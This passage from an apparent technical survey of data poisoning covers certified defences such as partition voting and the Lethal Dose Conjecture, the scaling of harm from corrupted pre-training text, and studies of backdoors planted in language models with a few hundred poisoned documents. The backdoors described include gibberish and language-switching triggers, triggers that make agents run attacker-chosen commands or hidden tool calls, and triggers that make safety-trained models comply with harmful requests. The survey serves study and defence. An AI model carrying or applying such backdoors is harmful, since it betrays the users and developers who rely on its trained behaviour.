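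In two 2026 studies, pre-training weakened existing perturbations. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze different parts of a pre-trained ResNet-18 and trained the rest on perturbed CIFAR-10 images. With error-minimising noise, accuracy was 64.93% when the first two of the network's four blocks were frozen and 43.15% when the last two were, compared with 18.47% for training from scratch. With autoregressive perturbations, the gap between freezing the first two blocks and training from scratch was larger (79.27% against 12.41%). Wang and colleagues argue that early layers trained on natural images respond mainly to natural patterns and filter out the noise.

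In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of a pre-trained ResNet-18. It reached 61.82% accuracy when trained on data with error-minimising noise, compared with 84.10% on clean data. This 22-point drop is close to the 26 and 29 points in the middle row of the table, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the type of perturbation. One earlier method barely lowered accuracy, while another reduced it to 23.17%.

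Li and colleagues also designed perturbations for pre-trained networks that reduced accuracy to 14.40%. Their method, BAIT, trains a network briefly on perturbed images with the correct labels, then adjusts the perturbations so that adding the "cat" pattern to a picture of a dog makes the network predict "cat". It repeats these two steps until the network's predictions follow the pattern rather than the object. Using a pre-trained network to craft ordinary error-minimising noise hardly strengthened the attack (accuracy was 59.84%), so the new objective seems to matter more than knowing about the pre-training.

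BAIT shows that starting from pre-trained weights is not a reliable defence when the victim trains every layer. Li and colleagues did not test it against a frozen extractor, so the small drops in the table's last row may also apply to BAIT. Heavy image compression removed most of BAIT's effect, raising accuracy to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed to the same degree. Neither 2026 study covers an attacker who adds a few per cent of poisoned images to clean data.

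### Fine-tuning on bad data without a crafted attack

Studies of larger pre-trained models have mostly looked at data that is simply wrong, and their results are mixed. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the language model GPT-4o on data that was 10% incorrect dramatically reduced its performance and safety compared with the original model. Image classifiers tolerate a much higher share of random wrong labels. But the original GPT-4o had not been fine-tuned, so some of the drop could come from the fine-tuning itself.

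*Corrupted but Not Broken* (2025) suggests that such damage can leave most of a model's ability intact. The researchers fine-tuned a model that answers questions about images on 100,000 examples, 60% of which had corrupted answers. Its average score was 39.1. Disabling fewer than 1.4% of its weights, chosen because they mattered only for the corrupted examples, raised the score to 57.1, close to the 59.3 scored by a model fine-tuned on 40,000 clean examples alone. To repeat this repair, a developer would first need to know which examples were corrupted.

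## Proven limits on what a few poisoned points can change

The accuracy drops in these experiments are only lower bounds on the damage poison can do. A certificate gives an upper bound by proving that a prediction stays the same whatever the attacker does, as long as they poison no more than a stated number of training points.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, presented what they describe as the first certified defence against an attacker who can insert or delete arbitrary training images. It works as follows:

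1. Split the training set into k parts. A hash function, calculated from each image alone, decides which part the image goes into. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train a separate network on each part.
3. Run all k networks on a new image and predict the label with the most votes.

An inserted image lands in one part, so it can change only one network. At worst, that network's vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. A gap of g votes therefore survives about g/2 insertions. If n_c is the number of votes for the winning label c, the exact certificate is

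$$\bar{\rho} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The indicator adds 1 for labels that come before c in the list, because ties go to the earlier label.

Suppose 11 networks vote on an image of a 7, with eight votes for "7", two for "1" and one for "9". Two well-placed poisoned images could change the count to six to four, and the prediction would still be "7". A third would make it five to five, and the tie would go to "1". The formula gives (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5, which rounds down to 2.

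The proof assumes nothing about what the poisoned images look like or how the attacker found them, so better optimisation can't break it. It does require that inserting one image never moves others between parts, so the hash depends only on the image itself. Training must also produce the same network every time from the same data, so Levine and Feizi sort the images and fix the random seeds. Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered image may land in a different part.

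*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger has no effect on networks trained on clean data.

### Certified sizes and the accuracy lost to splitting

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The median certified size is the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified. The traffic signs come from a German dataset with 43 classes.

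| Dataset | Parts (k) | Images per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
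| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The best certificate for MNIST covers about 0.85% of the training set, but the best for CIFAR-10 covers only 0.018%. An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 25 points more than the vote of 50 networks, partly because Levine and Feizi used an older design for those networks.

These certificates are far too small to cover the 3% budgets used in the attack experiments. No certificate can exceed k/2, half the number of parts the training set is split into. Certifying a CIFAR-10 prediction against 1,500 insertions, or 3% of the training set, would therefore take at least 3,000 parts of about 17 images each. Networks trained on 50 images are already right only 23% of the time.

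The defence does much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every network can then learn its features from all the images without their labels, so only the labels need to be split. With 1,000 parts, this version had 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certified size of 392 changed labels. On MNIST 1s and 7s, it had 95.5% accuracy, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007.

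Most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from learning features from a small part of the data. A developer with a trusted pre-trained feature extractor should be able to avoid much of that loss, even against inserted images, because the poison would affect only the small classifiers trained on top of it.

### Gradient canceling against the vote

Lu and colleagues tested gradient canceling against this defence on MNIST, setting ε to 0.8% to roughly match the median certified size. The table below covers the 1,200-part version. Each poisoned accuracy is the clean accuracy of the same set-up minus the reported drop.

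| Model | Single model, clean | Single model, poisoned | Vote, clean | Vote, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 84.10% | 91.33% | 86.65% |
| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 95.79% | 94.65% | 93.36% |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 96.36% | 95.53% | 93.87% |

Voting reduced the accuracy drops by about 40%. But splitting the data lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy by 3.60 points, more than the 2.77 points that a single network lost to the poison. Against this attack alone, either network would be more accurate without the defence, and only logistic regression gained from it.

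For the convolutional network, the certificate covered 47.22% of test images, so it guaranteed accuracy of only about 47%. Accuracy under the attack was about 94%. Lu and colleagues observe that voting reduced the attack's accuracy drop by a percentage roughly equal to the percentage of test images certified. For logistic regression with 3,000 parts, voting removed 4.04 of the 8.25 points lost (49%), and 49.23% of images were certified. The certificate doesn't imply this relationship, and the match is looser for the convolutional network with 1,200 parts, where voting removed 40% of the drop and 47% of images were certified.

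Part of the gap between 47% and 94% may come from an attack that is far from optimal against a vote. Another part comes from the certificate, which treats each test image separately and allows the attacker to use the whole poisoning budget against that image, whereas an indiscriminate attacker has to use the same poison for every test image.

For example, suppose three networks vote on three images with two possible labels. Networks 1 and 2 are right about image A, networks 2 and 3 about image B, and networks 1 and 3 about image C. One poisoned point could overturn any one of these votes, so none of the images has a certificate against one insertion. But a point that corrupts network 1 changes the outcome only for A and C, because network 1 was already wrong about B. By symmetry, corrupting any one network leaves one image correct, so one insertion can't reduce accuracy below a third.

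*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a collective certificate of this kind for partitioned models. It gives a lower bound on the fraction of a group of test points that stay correct when the attacker has a single budget for all of them. This is closer to what a defender against indiscriminate poisoning needs.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Other defences might certify more than this one, but Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit that would apply to all of them. For a given test input, let n be the number of clean training examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to predict the label reliably. They conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. With a larger budget, an attacker who knows the clean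 distribution and can insert and remove examples could reduce the prediction to chance or worse.

For example, if a prediction takes 100 examples to learn and the training set has 50,000, the limit is around 500 poisoned points. If the prediction takes 1,000 examples to learn, the limit is around 50.

The rare input v from the malicious-noise bound shows where the formula comes from. If v makes up a share p of the data, a training set needs about 1/p examples to include it even once. An attacker can relabel every copy of v by changing about pN examples, which is N divided by 1/p.

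Wang and colleagues also prove a more general version. For two data distributions U and V, let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Reliably telling U from V takes at least about 1/δ clean examples. An attacker can make a dataset of N examples drawn from U look exactly like one drawn from V by changing δN examples on average. So if the correct label for the test input differs between U and V, the learner can't be right in both cases.

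They prove the conjecture itself in three settings:

- The data form k clusters, each containing one class, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster. This takes a number of examples proportional to k, and poisoning a share of about 1/k defeats any defence.
- There are m unrelated inputs, and the learner has to memorise each label separately. The example count and the poisoned share are then about m and 1/m.
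- Each of k classes is a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction. The learner needs more examples, and tolerates less poison, when the test input is almost as close to another class's centre as to its own.

The proofs also apply only to some learners. They exclude, for example, one that always answers "cat" regardless of the training labels. For photographs, the claim is still a conjecture.

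If it is true, collecting more data raises the number of poisoned points a defence can tolerate, but not the share. A larger dataset would therefore help against an attacker who can post only 500 images, but not against one who controls 1% of the data. Lu and colleagues found earlier that larger training sets were more resistant to poisoning even at a fixed ε, but they tested particular attacks on ordinary training, not the best attack on the best defence.

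Easier tasks should tolerate a larger share of poison, and the certified poison sizes for MNIST and CIFAR-10 fit that prediction. MNIST is the easier task, since a network needs twenty training images to be right about half the time, compared with several hundred for CIFAR-10.

The conjecture also implies that partition voting is about as good as a defence can be. If each network needs n examples, a dataset of N examples can be split into N/n parts, and the certificate is proportional to the number of parts. The certificate can then be improved only by finding networks that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues used stronger image augmentation to let CIFAR-10 networks reach the same accuracy with half as much data. The certified sizes roughly doubled at similar accuracy, and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

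All of this concerns one prediction at a time. Suya and colleagues argue that the conjecture may overestimate the power of indiscriminate attacks, since one set of poisoned points may not be able to affect many different test inputs at once. A defence could therefore be near the limit for a targeted attack while its certificate greatly underestimates how well total accuracy would hold up.

### Test-time certificates and their units

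Randomised smoothing takes a similar vote at test time, over many copies of an input with random Gaussian noise added. If the network gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the prediction can't change within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so p = 0.9 gives 1.28. If the decision boundary near the image is flat and 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image is 1.28σ from the boundary. The attacker has to move it that far before half the copies fall on the wrong side. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used a result from hypothesis testing to show that no other shape of boundary would let the attacker succeed with a smaller move.

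With noise of σ = 0.5 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, 90% agreement certifies a distance of 0.64. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, which would take about 99.97% agreement to certify with the same noise. More noise would reduce the agreement required but make the images harder to recognise. Splitting the training set into more parts involves a similar trade-off.

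The radius of 0.64 is a distance between images for one finished model, while the certificate of 509 on MNIST is the number of training images that the attacker can insert or delete, whatever the images look like. Neither can be converted into the other. The certified accuracies aren't comparable either, because the 32.24% proven accuracy of the verifiably trained network on RobustBench refers to small changes to every test image, while the 50% for the CIFAR-10 vote refers to nine arbitrary insertions or deletions in the training set.

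Even two poisoning certificates can be hard to compare. Weber and colleagues applied smoothing to the training data, with a budget for the total change across all pixels in all images. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest certificate Weber's team reported for 13,007 MNIST images was equivalent to 2 pixels. The partition certificate tolerates hundreds of arbitrary images but gives no protection against unlearnable examples, because a faint change to every training image could affect every network in the vote.

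*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measures an attack by how early it starts or how long it lasts. It objects to counting poisoned points when data comes from the web, because an attacker can always post more. The proposed defence trains a new model in each period on the most recent data and takes a vote among recent models. If each model uses data from n periods, an attack lasting τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 models, however many items the attacker posts. This bound relies on publication dates that the attacker can't forge.

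In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) set separate limits on how many training examples the attacker can change, how much each image and label can change, and how much the test input can change. They certify a region of permitted combinations instead of a single number. Their attacker can alter training examples but not add or remove them.

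### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

The original partition certificate is pessimistic because it assumes that a single poisoned point can always change its network's vote. A network trained on hundreds of images may barely change in response to one wrong label. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the networks to calculate the worst-case vote, but only for attacks that change labels.

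Partitioning is harder for graphs because their data points are connected. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) assigns each edge to a part according to the features of the two nodes it joins. Each edge or label then belongs to exactly one part, so the counting argument still applies.

Rose and Oprea cite two other methods that certify training without a vote. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) extend abstract interpretation, a program-analysis technique, to certify gradient-based training. Saxena and colleagues (2026) derive certificates from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the model.

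### Whether effective poison must be detectable

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue that poison strong enough to work must leave a detectable statistical trace. They assume that the order of clean examples carries no information. Poisoned data that has its intended effect, they argue, can't be statistically independent of the clean data the way a second clean sample would be. Their test checks for this dependence, whereas a certificate limits the damage without finding the poison. The test's guarantee holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

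The guarantee requires a data source that was clean at some point. In Wang, Levine and Feizi's result about U and V, an attacker can change a dataset from U so that it has exactly the same distribution as clean data from V. No test that uses only this dataset can tell the two cases apart, so the defender needs some knowledge of the clean source.

Developers who scrape the web may not have a trustworthy clean sample. Even if they do, unpoisoned data changes over time. In the news headlines that Wang and Feizi used, most categories appeared in only some of the months, so comparing new data with old data could raise a false alarm.

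The theorem also guarantees only that detection is better than guessing, so a test that is right 51% of the time would satisfy it. Wang and colleagues prove that a small audit's chance of raising an alarm on poisoned data can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most δ times the number of examples checked. If poison changes the distribution by 0.1%, checking 100 examples gives an advantage of at most 10 percentage points. The bound doesn't limit a check of a whole dataset of 50,000 examples.

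Esfandiari and colleagues report detection rates in experiments that are better than their theoretical bound. Their test missed 1.2 percentage points more of the poison than the best earlier detector on traffic signs and 0.5 points less on CIFAR, with slightly fewer false alarms on both. They define poisoning in terms of triggers, so these results are about backdoors. Indiscriminate poison is easier to notice because it lowers accuracy on clean held-out images, but a developer who has always trained on poisoned data has no earlier accuracy for comparison.

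## Corrupted text in language-model pre-training

Developers pre-train large language models on far more text than anyone could check, much of it from the public web. Random gibberish in that text makes a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and how much worse depends on the poisoned share λ. Planting a triggered response takes much less poisoned text. In one experiment, 250 documents made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even when those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

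A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. It learns to make these predictions during pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, from billions of tokens of text. Its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Researchers often report the exponential of the average loss, called perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

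### Random corruption and perplexity on clean text

Halder and colleagues pre-trained models with between 135 million and 1.29 billion weights on web text mixed with a controlled share of poison. The smallest model trained on 8.7 billion tokens and the largest on 39.9 billion. In some runs the poison was random characters, and in others it was French text. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same design, number of training tokens and training schedule, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text that neither had seen:

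$$\Delta(\lambda) = \frac{\text{perplexity after poisoned training}}{\text{perplexity after clean training}} - 1 \;\approx\; C\,\lambda^{a}$$

The constant C and the exponent a come from fitting the results. The exponent determines how quickly the harm shrinks as the poisoned share falls.

| Exponent a | Reduction in harm when λ falls tenfold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | about 32-fold |
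| 2 | 100-fold |

The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed during training. The exponent started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both a and C were higher for larger models.

A higher C means more harm, but a higher exponent a means less harm at small λ. Suppose a larger model has twice the C of a smaller one and an exponent 0.3 higher. The same corruption does more harm to the larger model if λ is above about 10%, and less below that. The effect of size is also hard to separate from the effect of training length, because the exponents drift with training and the smallest model trained on about 64 tokens per weight, compared with about 21 for the 774-million-weight model.

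This poison was random gibberish, not text optimised to do damage. In Lu and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, crafted images did far more harm than mislabelled ones, so crafted text might also do more harm than gibberish. The fitted curves therefore describe accidental or careless corruption better than they describe a skilled attack.

The poisoned text also always contained a fixed marker that the clean test text lacked, so a model could learn to expect gibberish or French only after the marker. Corrupted text without the marker would probably harm ordinary predictions more.

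### Damage proportional to the square of the share

There is a theoretical reason to expect an exponent of 2. Suppose a model outputs a single number, and training minimises the average squared error. The clean values average 0 and the poisoned values average 10. If a share λ of the data is poisoned, the best output is the overall average, 10λ, which raises the average squared error on clean data by 100λ². Reducing the poisoned share from 10% to 1% therefore reduces the added error from 1 to 0.01.

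Halder and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general if the losses are smooth. Training on the mixture minimises

$$L_\lambda(w) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \lambda\,L_{\text{poison}}(w)$$

Let w₀ be the weights that minimise the clean loss, so that the clean gradient there is zero. Write g for the gradient of the poison's loss at w₀, and H for the Hessian of the clean loss. Close to w₀, the clean gradient is approximately H(w − w₀). The clean and poisoned gradients have to cancel, as they do at an attacker's target parameters, so for small λ

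$$H(w-w_0) + \lambda g \approx 0, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w - w_0 \approx -\lambda H^{-1} g$$

The weights move in proportion to λ. But the clean loss is flat at w₀, so a small move has no first-order effect on it, and only the second-order term remains:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(w) - L_{\text{clean}}(w_0) \;\approx\; \tfrac12 (w-w_0)^\top H\,(w-w_0) \;\approx\; \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\; g^\top H^{-1} g$$

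Doubling the share of corrupted text moves the weights twice as far and quadruples the increase in average loss. Cutting the share tenfold makes that increase a hundred times smaller. The relative increase in perplexity scales the same way, because it nearly equals the increase in average loss when both are small.

Training brings the average gradient with respect to the weights close to zero, but nothing does the same for the gradient with respect to an image's pixels. A small test-time perturbation can therefore raise the loss roughly in proportion to η, just as it changed the linear classifier's score. Halving the perturbation bound roughly halves this extra loss, whereas halving a small poisoned share cuts the harm to a quarter. This comparison is inferred from the mathematics, not from experiments. It doesn't show which attack does more harm at a given budget, because η and λ measure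 different things.

The quadratic rule assumes that the kind of poison stays the same as λ shrinks. The rule can fail if an attacker is able to make the poison more extreme at smaller λ, as with a single distant point in least-squares regression. If the poison's gradient has a maximum size, the rule still holds for small enough λ, but an attacker could greatly increase its constant by pushing the weights in directions where the clean loss is almost flat.

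The poisoned shares used against image classifiers may be too large for the quadratic rule to apply. When Lu and colleagues raised ε from 3% to 10%, gradient canceling's damage to ResNet-18 grew by only a fifth, but it would have grown roughly tenfold under the rule. The rule also describes loss rather than accuracy. The weights with the lowest loss need not have the lowest error rate, so a small amount of poison can still change accuracy in direct proportion to λ.

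### Why the measured exponents may differ from 2

The theorem assumes that clean training reaches the minimum of the clean loss, but real pre-training stops before that. The clean gradient is then not zero, so moving the weights slightly can change the clean loss in proportion to λ. The training text is also a finite sample, so the weights that fit it best are not quite the best for new text, and this adds another term proportional to λ.

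Poison also takes the place of clean text. Because the clean and poisoned models trained on the same total number of tokens, a poisoned share of 10% meant 10% fewer clean tokens. In a formula that *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) proposes for pre-training loss, the part due to limited data is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{D^{\,b}\,Q^{\,c}}$$

where D is the amount of data, Q is its quality on a scale up to 1, and b and c are positive constants. If Q falls in proportion to the corrupted share, so that Q = 1 − λ, the loss rises in proportion to λ when λ is small. This gives an exponent of 1.

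A sum of linear and quadratic terms can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. For example, if the harm from a corrupted share λ of the text is λ + 20λ², it is 0.012 at a 1% share and 0.3 at a 10% share. That 25-fold increase corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4.

Halder and colleagues argue that a linear term does not explain the exponents of their larger models. They propose that the cause is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. They work this out exactly for a regression model in which each example gives information about only one weight. The chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so extreme examples are more common when q is smaller. The learner clips anything larger than a threshold τ. Lowering τ limits the poison's influence but discards more information from extreme clean examples.

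When there are many clean examples for every weight, the harm is proportional to

$$\Big(A\,\tau^{-(q-1)} + B\,\lambda\,\tau\Big)^2$$

with A and B constant. The first term is the clean information lost and the second is the influence of the poison. The best threshold makes the two terms about the same size, which happens when τ is proportional to λ^(−1/q). The harm is then proportional to λ^(2−2/q). For q = 2 the exponent is 1, and it approaches 2 as extreme examples become rarer.

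When each weight has only a few clean examples, the exponent is instead q/(q+2), or 0.5 for q = 2. A single poisoned example can have a large effect on such a weight because little clean data outweighs it. Reducing λ makes the poison hit fewer weights, but it does not make each hit less harmful. Simulations of the regression model agreed with both formulas. With q = 2, the fitted exponent moved from 1 to 0.5 as the amount of data per weight fell.

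Halder and colleagues hypothesize that something similar happens in language models, with limited training time acting like the clipping threshold. As in the one-weight example of a short training run, training learns steep directions quickly and leaves nearly flat ones mostly unlearned. Longer training picks up more of the remaining clean information but also lets the poison move the weights further in the flat directions. If there are enough nearly flat directions, balancing these effects gives a fractional exponent.

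The evidence for this is thin so far. Halder and colleagues measured the curvature of a model with 168 million weights after 3 billion training tokens and found signs of the required number of nearly flat directions. They say experiments have not yet validated several of their other assumptions.

The derivation also gives a fractional exponent when training time increases in a particular way as λ falls, but the experiments compare models after equal amounts of training. Halder and colleagues connect the two by assuming that their training runs were about the right length. At any fixed training time, their formula is a sum of terms in λ and λ², so the measured exponents between 1 and 2 could simply reflect a mix of these terms. They also warn that the fitted law may not hold for very small shares of corrupted text, so using it to estimate the harm from a few hundred documents in a web-scale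 dataset would be risky.

Even crafted poison could barely raise the loss on clean text for a learner with unlimited data and capacity, because the learner would reproduce the mixture of clean and poisoned documents exactly. If a tenth of the documents are poisoned, it gives each clean document at least 90% of the probability it would have given without the poison. The loss on the whole document rises by at most −log(0.9), or about 0.105, which over 500 tokens raises perplexity by at most about 0.02%. Any larger increase must come from the limits of a real model, its data or its training. However, this bound does not apply to prompts that never occur in clean documents, and a backdoor's trigger can be such a prompt.

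### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Before 2025, studies of pre-training poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. For a large model, even 0.1% would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data or a fixed number of documents.

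They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data and repeated every run with three random seeds, which gave 72 models. The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

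| Model weights | Standard training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was more than 200 for every model size by the end of training.

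The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not noticeably weaken the backdoor. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution, but the results were also similar in the extra runs, which varied the amount of clean data fourfold for models of the same size. The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training, after the models had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

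In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack required more examples when many of them fell in the same batch, possibly because training then included fewer separate updates on poisoned data.

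In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. The trigger in these experiments made a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. When the number of poisoned examples was fixed, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

### Why clean data does not cancel a trigger

A model with two weights shows how a fixed number of documents could be enough. Suppose the model has to choose between continuing a text normally and producing gibberish. Its score for continuing normally is

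$$s = b + v\,t$$

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The probability of a normal continuation is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At the start, b = 3 and v = 0, so the model continues normally about 95% of the time with or without the trigger.

The gradients of the loss for one document are

| Document | Gradient for b | Gradient for v |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no trigger | −1/(1 + e^s) | 0 |
| Poisoned, with trigger | 1/(1 + e^(−s)) | 1/(1 + e^(−s)) |

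Training moves each weight against its gradient. Poisoned documents lower both weights, b and v. Clean documents raise b again but don't change v, because v is multiplied by t, which is always 0 in clean text.

Suppose the clean documents hold b at 3, and each document changes v by 0.1 times its gradient. After about 40 poisoned documents, gibberish and normal text are equally likely when the trigger is present. After about 120, the probability of gibberish is 88%. These numbers depend on the step size, but not on how many clean documents the model also trains on.

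An attacker who wants gibberish without a trigger has to change b, and here the clean documents do counteract the poisoned ones. If b is the only weight adjusted, training converges to a gibberish probability equal to the poisoned share λ, so the attacker would need half of the training data to make gibberish as likely as normal text. In Kearns and Li's worst case, the attacker likewise has to match the number of clean copies of a rare input, but a trigger that never occurs in clean data has no such copies.

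The fine-tuning results fit this picture. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of ordinary instructions, which presumably had little effect on how the model responds to a harmful request with a trigger. The number of clean examples in which the model refused a harmful request always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment did not test whether adding many more refusals would have weakened the attack.

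A backdoor may require only a very small change to the weights. For a linear model, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) considers the clean weights plus a component along the trigger's direction. As the trigger's strength α grows, that component shrinks as 1/√α, but the trigger's contribution to the score grows as √α. The weights can therefore approach the clean ones while the model becomes more confident in the attacker's chosen answer on triggered inputs. The clean data's gradient is zero at the clean optimum, so the poison alone determines which way the weights first move from there.

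A real language model processes the trigger with weights it also uses for ordinary text, so clean training can disturb the backdoor. Many training methods also apply weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In the two-weight model, this would slowly erase v during a long stretch of clean training, so the attacker would need somewhat more poison for a larger dataset. The near-constant counts suggest that these effects were weak at the scales tested.

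### Clean behaviour and further training

In the two-weight model, v has no effect on prompts without the trigger, so the backdoor does not harm ordinary output. Souly and colleagues found much the same in real models, where those with the gibberish backdoor still wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent. The language-switching models rarely switched without the trigger, even when the prompt contained a similar phrase. The fine-tuned models scored about as well on standard language benchmarks as models fine-tuned without poison.

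However, poison with a trigger can still worsen clean behaviour. Halder and colleagues' poison also had a fixed marker, but it raised perplexity on clean text. They poisoned a larger share of the data than backdoor studies usually do, which displaced more clean text and gave the poison more influence on shared weights.

More training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Once the attack succeeded almost every time, Souly and colleagues trained the model for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. They compared only three mixtures and did not draw a general rule from them. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

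Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a backdoor meant to cause a more dangerous behaviour, running a command chosen by the attacker. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer.

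The attack survived all three stages of clean training. With one type of trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than testing each prompt once would. If every prompt had the same chance of success, a rate of about 8% per attempt would produce that result. Still, an agent in regular use may encounter a trigger many times, and the attacker may need only one success.

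Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

### How far the constant count extends

The 250-document result is for a simple behaviour, producing gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this is much easier than following a complex plan to steal data, and that the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The result makes poisoning a more plausible threat to those models, but it doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in them.

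The newer pre-training results also suggest that harder behaviours need more poison. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. With a second type of trigger, the success rate in their largest model was only 10.5%, even with 32 attempts per prompt. The agents were also trained further before the test, so the difficulty of the behaviour is not the only difference between the studies.

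The attack's success rate rose with model size in these experiments. With the more effective trigger, it was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three trained on the same amount of data, so the larger models learned more from the same poison. The attack still had some success against the largest model when the poisoned share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents.

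*SilentCall* (2026) partly replicates this result for fine-tuning. Its backdoor makes an agent issue hidden calls to software tools. Across 161 runs on a model with 4 billion weights, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. The clean data kept the model from misbehaving when the trigger was absent. In the two-weight model, clean documents do the same by keeping b from shifting.

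This suggests that the threshold depends more on the behaviour than on dataset size. But *SilentCall* varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, whereas Souly and colleagues varied it a hundredfold in their fine-tuning experiments, so it is a weaker test of whether the threshold stays constant as datasets grow. The high threshold also shows that controlling a large share of a small dataset is not always enough for an attack to succeed.

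## Getting corrupted data into scraped datasets

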